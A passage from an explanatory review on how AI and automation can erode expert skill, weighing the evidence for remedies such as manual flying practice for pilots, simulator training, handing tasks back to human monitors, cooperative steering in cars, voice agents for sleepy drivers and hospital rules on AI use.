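*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found similar evidence in real practice, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite student contests. These elite competitors may have used AI to practise more effectively. But the study is correlational, and people who were already struggling may have turned to AI more.

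AI may also remove one of the ordinary ways senior staff learn what a newcomer doesn't know. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers. Twelve of them no longer asked senior colleagues how to code something, because AI answered those questions, but they still asked about business rules and the overall design. A senior developer who never hears the basic questions may assume that the junior knows the answers.

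### What clinicians fear

In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned that over-reliance on AI would cause deskilling. Lenharo describes them as worried about losing their skills, while TechTarget's *Survey* says they expect deskilling to be one of the greatest risks of over-reliance. These attitudes differ because a doctor may see a serious risk to the profession without feeling personally at risk. Neither description means that anyone has noticed a loss of skill.

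The share of worried doctors also varies between surveys, probably because the questions are worded differently. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, with 1,692 respondents, found that 88% were concerned about skill loss, including those who were only mildly concerned. Diagnostic Imaging reports a different survey of clinicians in which only 39% were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skill.

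Measured skill loss is much rarer than fear of it, partly because few researchers have looked for it. Of the three colonoscopy studies that tested doctors without AI after they had worked with it, one found a decline. Yet according to the subheading of Lenharo's article, studies show that AI degrades the abilities of doctors and software engineers. The article cites the Polish colonoscopy study and the Trio trial as support, but the Trio trial didn't measure lost ability, and the article omits the Japanese study, which found no decline.

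Many doctors also worry that AI will erode their skills, though most don't yet use it for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. They are mostly predicting a future loss, so their worry doesn't confirm that skills are already fading, and the lack of measured loss so far doesn't prove them wrong.

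Doctors' fears about skill loss have more experimental support when they concern trainees. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 70% of doctors in the same survey were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among medical students and residents. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more worried about skill loss than their older colleagues. The Trio trial shows that people can learn less when AI helps them, but it lasted only an hour, compared with years for a residency. The closest medical evidence is the Norwegian colonoscopy study, which was inconclusive about whether AI had slowed inexperienced doctors' progress.

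## What keeps supervising experts skilled and engaged?

Regular practice without the machine is the best-supported way to keep an expert's skill, although nobody has established how much is enough. Giving people back part of the task seems to improve their attention, at least for a while. Researchers have tested most other remedies on ordinary drivers or on people learning a task, and hospitals are adopting rules that no trial has shown to work. An expert practicing without the machine may also serve patients or passengers less well than with it.

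### Flying by hand more often

Airline pilots get little practice flying by hand. At three large airlines, they averaged less than five minutes of manual flying per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

The studies of Airbus and Boeing 737 pilots suggest that flying by hand more often helps pilots stay skilled, since recent practice predicted precision better than experience over a whole career. But the studies compared pilots who already practised different amounts, and nobody assigned some pilots to practise more and measured the gain. We therefore don't know how many approaches a month a long-haul captain would need to fly by hand to reach a short-haul pilot's level.

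A refresher may work quickly. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes, in which flying skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. This is more encouraging for a pilot about to practise an approach than for one whose autopilot has just disconnected near a stall. It also provides little evidence about how quickly pilots regain skill in navigating and diagnosing faults, which the 747 pilots found harder than steering.

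Current rules don't guarantee pilots much practice at flying by hand. Recency rules limit how long pilots may go without flying, but a pilot can fly often and still do very little by hand. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) notes that airline pilots must pass proficiency checks every year but that no rule specifically requires regular manual practice between them. Checks on ordinary flights mostly assess whether crews follow procedures and work well together.

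Leonidov proposes a training programme and uses a formula for forgetting to decide how often pilots should practise:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill at the start, R(t) is what remains after time t without practice, and λ is the rate of loss. Leonidov assumes that cognitive skills fall by 30% in four months and wants pilots to keep at least 80%, so they would need to practise about every two and a half months. If the loss were 15% instead, they would need to practise every five and a half months. The interval therefore depends heavily on the rate of loss, which nobody has measured well. Leonidov cites the 747 simulator experiment for the 30% figure, but that experiment tested each pilot only once, so it couldn't measure a decline.

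*Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's non-binding advice to airlines, sensibly tells them to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for them. It recommends that airlines instead encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and let the captain judge whether the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition allow it.

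The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of automation, including none, because flying by hand with the flight director on leaves out much of the mental work.

Some airlines' policies hinder pilots from practising manual flying. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that only 36% of pilots in a 2019 International Air Transport Association survey said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. Fear of flight-data monitoring also discourages pilots from practising, so RASG-PA advises airlines to accept larger deviations from practising crews until they improve. Airlines that do this still have to identify which unsteady approaches are dangerous.

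Long-haul crews are harder to help because they make few landings, and on the longest flights they share the landings with relief pilots. The FAA asks airlines to give relief pilots regular time at the controls. *Flying the Needles* recommends letting pilots fly both short and long routes, or move between them more often. This would probably work if frequent landings keep pilots precise, but the researchers didn't test it, and airlines would have to keep pilots qualified on two types of aircraft.

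### Surprises in the simulator

Pilots can practise emergencies in a simulator without endangering anyone. US airlines must train pilots in manoeuvres such as recovering from a stall, flying with unreliable airspeed readings and handling an engine failure during takeoff. However, the FAA warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their underlying skill.

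The 747 experiment supports that warning. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training coped no better with the false airspeed than those who hadn't. The FAA therefore recommends adding scenarios that pilots don't expect, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or air traffic control guidance. It also says that accident reports link manual flying errors during abnormal events to weak cognitive skills, so an hour of practice at holding a course would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

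Competency-based training, a newer approach, aims to prepare pilots for failures that nobody has anticipated. Instructors rate nine general abilities, including manual control of the flight path and problem solving, instead of mainly checking set tasks. Boeing and the UN's aviation agency favour it, but the FAA has not fully endorsed it and planned to study it further in 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*. Supporters hope that a pilot who stays calm and shares out the work well during an electrical fault will do the same during an unknown one. That is plausible, but the 747 pilots' trouble with unfamiliar failures is a reason to test the approach before relying on it.

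### Handing the task back

Supervisors could also practise briefly during a shift if the machine returned a task to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system handled the engine. They also had to notice when that system failed.

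The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

All the groups missed most failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were given the task back for ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterwards. Briefly doing a task by hand can evidently improve how well people monitor it later.

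There are at least two possible reasons. People who have just handled the engine themselves may know better what to look for, which fits Endsley and Kiris's view that passive processing puts people out of the loop. Or the change may have broken the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Researchers could test these explanations by giving another group ten minutes of an unrelated task. If that worked just as well, supervisors might need only variety, which is easier to provide than a safe handover.

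The experiment was about attention, and it was too short to show any effect on skill. Only 40 minutes remained after the period of manual control, so it is also unclear how often a supervisor would need one. Scallen and Hancock (2001) studied the idea with pilots in a simulator in *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, and they still described systematic research on it as sparse.

However, returning a task adds work, possibly at a busy moment, and each handover can cause confusion about who is in control. Returning tasks only to people who monitor poorly would spare everyone else these problems, but an employer would first have to identify the poor monitors. In the laboratory, the researchers made the automation fail often enough to score people's monitoring. An autopilot hardly ever fails, so an airline would have to stage failures in a simulator to score its pilots.

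### Deciding before the machine does

Experts who must record their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't start from that answer. They also keep practising the whole task, so this requirement might protect both their skill and their independent judgment.

When the British mammography readers could see the software's marks, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Readers who first wrote down an unaided opinion might catch more of these cancers. But they might still abandon a correct suspicion after seeing that the software had marked nothing, and the experiment didn't test whether they would.

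Judging a case before seeing the machine's output takes time, as people checking an AI system's test marks found when they first graded every answer themselves. It could also increase a different kind of error, in which doctors who have settled on a diagnosis defend it when the machine suggests a better one.

VietNamNet's news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* ("Is AI eroding doctors' skills?") lists some milder options. The software could delay its suggestion or ask doctors to justify accepting it. It could also show which parts of an image influenced its answer, so that doctors have to think about the reasons.

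If a hospital requires a justification only from doctors who accept the software's advice, rejecting it becomes the easier choice. Requiring one only from doctors who reject the advice would encourage agreement. Asking for a reason every time would be fairer, but busy doctors would probably soon paste in the same sentence. Highlighting parts of the image explains the software's answer but doesn't show what it missed.

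VietNamNet reports that no clinical trial has shown that any of these strategies prevents deskilling. The closest result is from the trial in which doctors scored higher when they also saw a traffic-light rating of ChatGPT's recommendations, but nobody tested the doctors later without AI.

The effect of such prompts on motivation is also uncertain. Faas and colleagues list them as one way to make oversight more stimulating, because people then use more of their skills. But the graders' experience suggests that repeating the machine's work soon feels pointless, so people might accept the prompts more readily if only some cases included them.

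### Learning with a less capable assistant

People who are still learning a job can work with software that does less of it for them. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues trained 102 participants on a manufacturing quality-control task. The AI made the decision itself for some participants and only helped others decide.

In a study by Passalacqua and colleagues, participants whose AI made the decisions felt less autonomous and less motivated by the work itself, engaged less with the task and learned less. Those who had made decisions during training coped better when the AI failed. The researchers conclude that trainees should use AI to help them decide.

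The experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues varied whether the machine took the step from analysing information to selecting an action, which Wickens and colleagues suspected of doing the most harm. Its result also agrees with the Trio trial, where people who left all the coding to the assistant scored worse than those who only asked it about concepts. But people in the Trio trial chose how to use the assistant, whereas Passalacqua and colleagues set how much the AI did, so their result is better evidence that the AI's design matters.

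The participants were learning the task and had no expertise to lose, so the experiment was about never-skilling. It also compared more AI with less AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have learned best without any. The main drawback of the training is that companies must design it and then revise it each time the technology changes.

This is one of the few remedies with evidence about motivation as well as skill. The tutors' mastery scores rose after researchers changed their software, and in the radiotherapy study, a display of colleagues' reasons reassured one physicist. Neither study had a comparison group.

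### Steering along with the car

Many cars with partial driving automation switch off steering support when the driver turns the wheel. Others keep it on while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. This design, called cooperative steering, might keep drivers involved because they can steer without switching the system back on each time.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do.

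In one video, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners with cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the pickup also weaved in and out of its lane, they were 48% less likely to say this, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of their own lane as they passed.

These are relative differences, so they don't show how many drivers are involved. A 48% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of drivers to 26%, or from 5% to under 3%. The figures also describe what people say they would do, and the Volvo trials show that drivers' behaviour can fall far short of their intentions.

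Each group in the survey included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, which partly controls for that difference. Most owners thought their car had cooperative steering whether or not it did, so any effect of the design must work mostly through habit. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, interprets it this way. But different kinds of people may buy different brands, and that would produce the same pattern.

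Cooperative steering takes little effort from drivers and could keep them ready to act. The survey didn't measure whether they noticed hazards sooner or steered better, which would require observing them on the road.

### A voice for sleepy drivers

Conversation might keep drivers awake when an automated car leaves them nothing to do. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a closed track in Australia with 40 drivers, whose average age was 57. The car had conditional automation, which lets drivers look away from the road as long as they take over when prompted.

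The participants watched videos for about 35 minutes while the car drove itself, then sat through seven dull three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, a voice agent based on a language model talked with 25 of them for two minutes, asking, for instance, what they could see around them. The other 15 heard nothing. The table gives the participants' average ratings of their own sleepiness on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 is the sleepiest.

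| Group | Before the drive | Shortly before the conversation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Without the agent | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Sleepiness fell by 1.1 points in the group that talked to the agent and rose by 0.6 in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. But drivers gave the last rating soon after the conversation, so the benefit may have been brief. Nobody in the comparison group listened to music or talked to a person, either of which might have worked just as well.

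Feeling awake also doesn't mean a driver is ready to take over. The car prompted everyone to take over on the last lap, but Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well the drivers did. They cite simulator research by Mahajan and others in which drivers with a simple voice agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. That agent spoke every three minutes, which some people might find hard to tolerate on a daily commute.

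Almost all the drivers said the agent woke them up, but they disagreed about whether they would want one. Some enjoyed it and tried to keep it talking, while others found it boring or disliked talking to a machine. A few worried that it would distract them. One driver reached for the steering wheel when the voice began, apparently mistaking it for a request to take over. Frequent conversation could therefore make real warnings harder to recognise.

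None of this has been tried on professional supervisors yet, and having a colleague present may not be enough on its own for them. Waymo's safety operators had a colleague in the car and still took pride in not showing that they were tired.

### New rules in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to guard against deskilling before anyone knows how common it is. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that they are adding safeguards for doctors' skills and independent judgment. The hospital group Banner Health, for example, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees may use it, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. The Association of American Medical Colleges says there is little evidence so far that AI will cause widespread loss of skill.

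DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule* describes a stricter rule at The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, where staff must be able to do a task without an AI tool before they use one for it. This should help against never-skilling, because trainees have to learn the task first. It does less against deskilling, since someone who could do the task on the first day may have forgotten how three years later, as the accountants did. The rule would also keep people from using AI for useful work they could never do alone, such as the revenue report the accountant Maya built.

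A hospital could go further and follow the airlines' example by holding regular sessions without AI and repeatedly testing unaided performance. The tests would at least reveal a decline, and they would be fairly cheap in radiology, where they could use stored scans.

The evidence that AI-free sessions preserve skill is mixed. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they did many examinations without AI. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their detection rate didn't fall. If AI did cause the Polish decline, switching it off for some patients isn't always enough, and doctors may also need feedback on how thoroughly they search.

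A trial of these sessions would be fairly simple to design. Some departments, chosen at random, would work without AI for one session a week, and all the doctors would take the same unaided test before the trial and a year later. Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals can't know whether one session a week is too little or more than they need.

An issue brief from AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, calls for investment in education and for closer work between doctors, computer scientists and human factors engineers. These recommendations are reasonable, but they are too general to settle practical questions, such as how often a head of radiology should turn the software off.

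### Who pays for practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models the economics of keeping a person involved in work that a machine does better. In the model, the employer loses some output now, but the person learns by doing and can step in if the machine fails.

The skill is also valuable to workers because they can take it to another employer, so a hospital that pays for practice may end up benefiting a competitor. In standard economic theory, workers pay for such general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. In the model, the ease of changing jobs also affects how much practice an employer offers and which workers get it.

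In medicine, having experts practise without AI may also harm patients. Suppose a breast screening programme examines 100,000 women a year and reads 5% of the scans without AI to keep its radiologists in practice. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the usual two readers did. At that rate, the programme would find about seven fewer cancers among those 5,000 women than it would have with AI.

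The practice could still make up for the loss by helping radiologists find seven more cancers among the other 95,000 women, for instance ones that the software misses. Their detection rate would only have to rise from 6.40 to about 6.47 per 1,000, an improvement of just over 1%. But a trial would have to be enormous to detect such a small gain, so the programme might never learn whether the practice helped or harmed patients overall. Even if it helped overall, the benefit would go to different women from those it harmed.

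Practising on cases where nobody can be hurt avoids much of this conflict. Radiologists can read old scans, including cancers that the software missed, and pilots can use simulators. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. Endoscopists have fewer options, because a stored video can train them to recognise a polyp but not to steer the tube and look behind the folds.

Some practice has to happen on real flights and with real patients, preferably in easy conditions. The FAA suggests flying manually during periods of low workload. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An Airbus crew chose to fly an approach by hand in good weather, and the aircraft's tail struck the runway.

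The conflict is also smaller where the machine adds little. Doctors at Zhou's hospital found no more adenomas with AI than without it, so they could practise unaided with no apparent harm to their patients.
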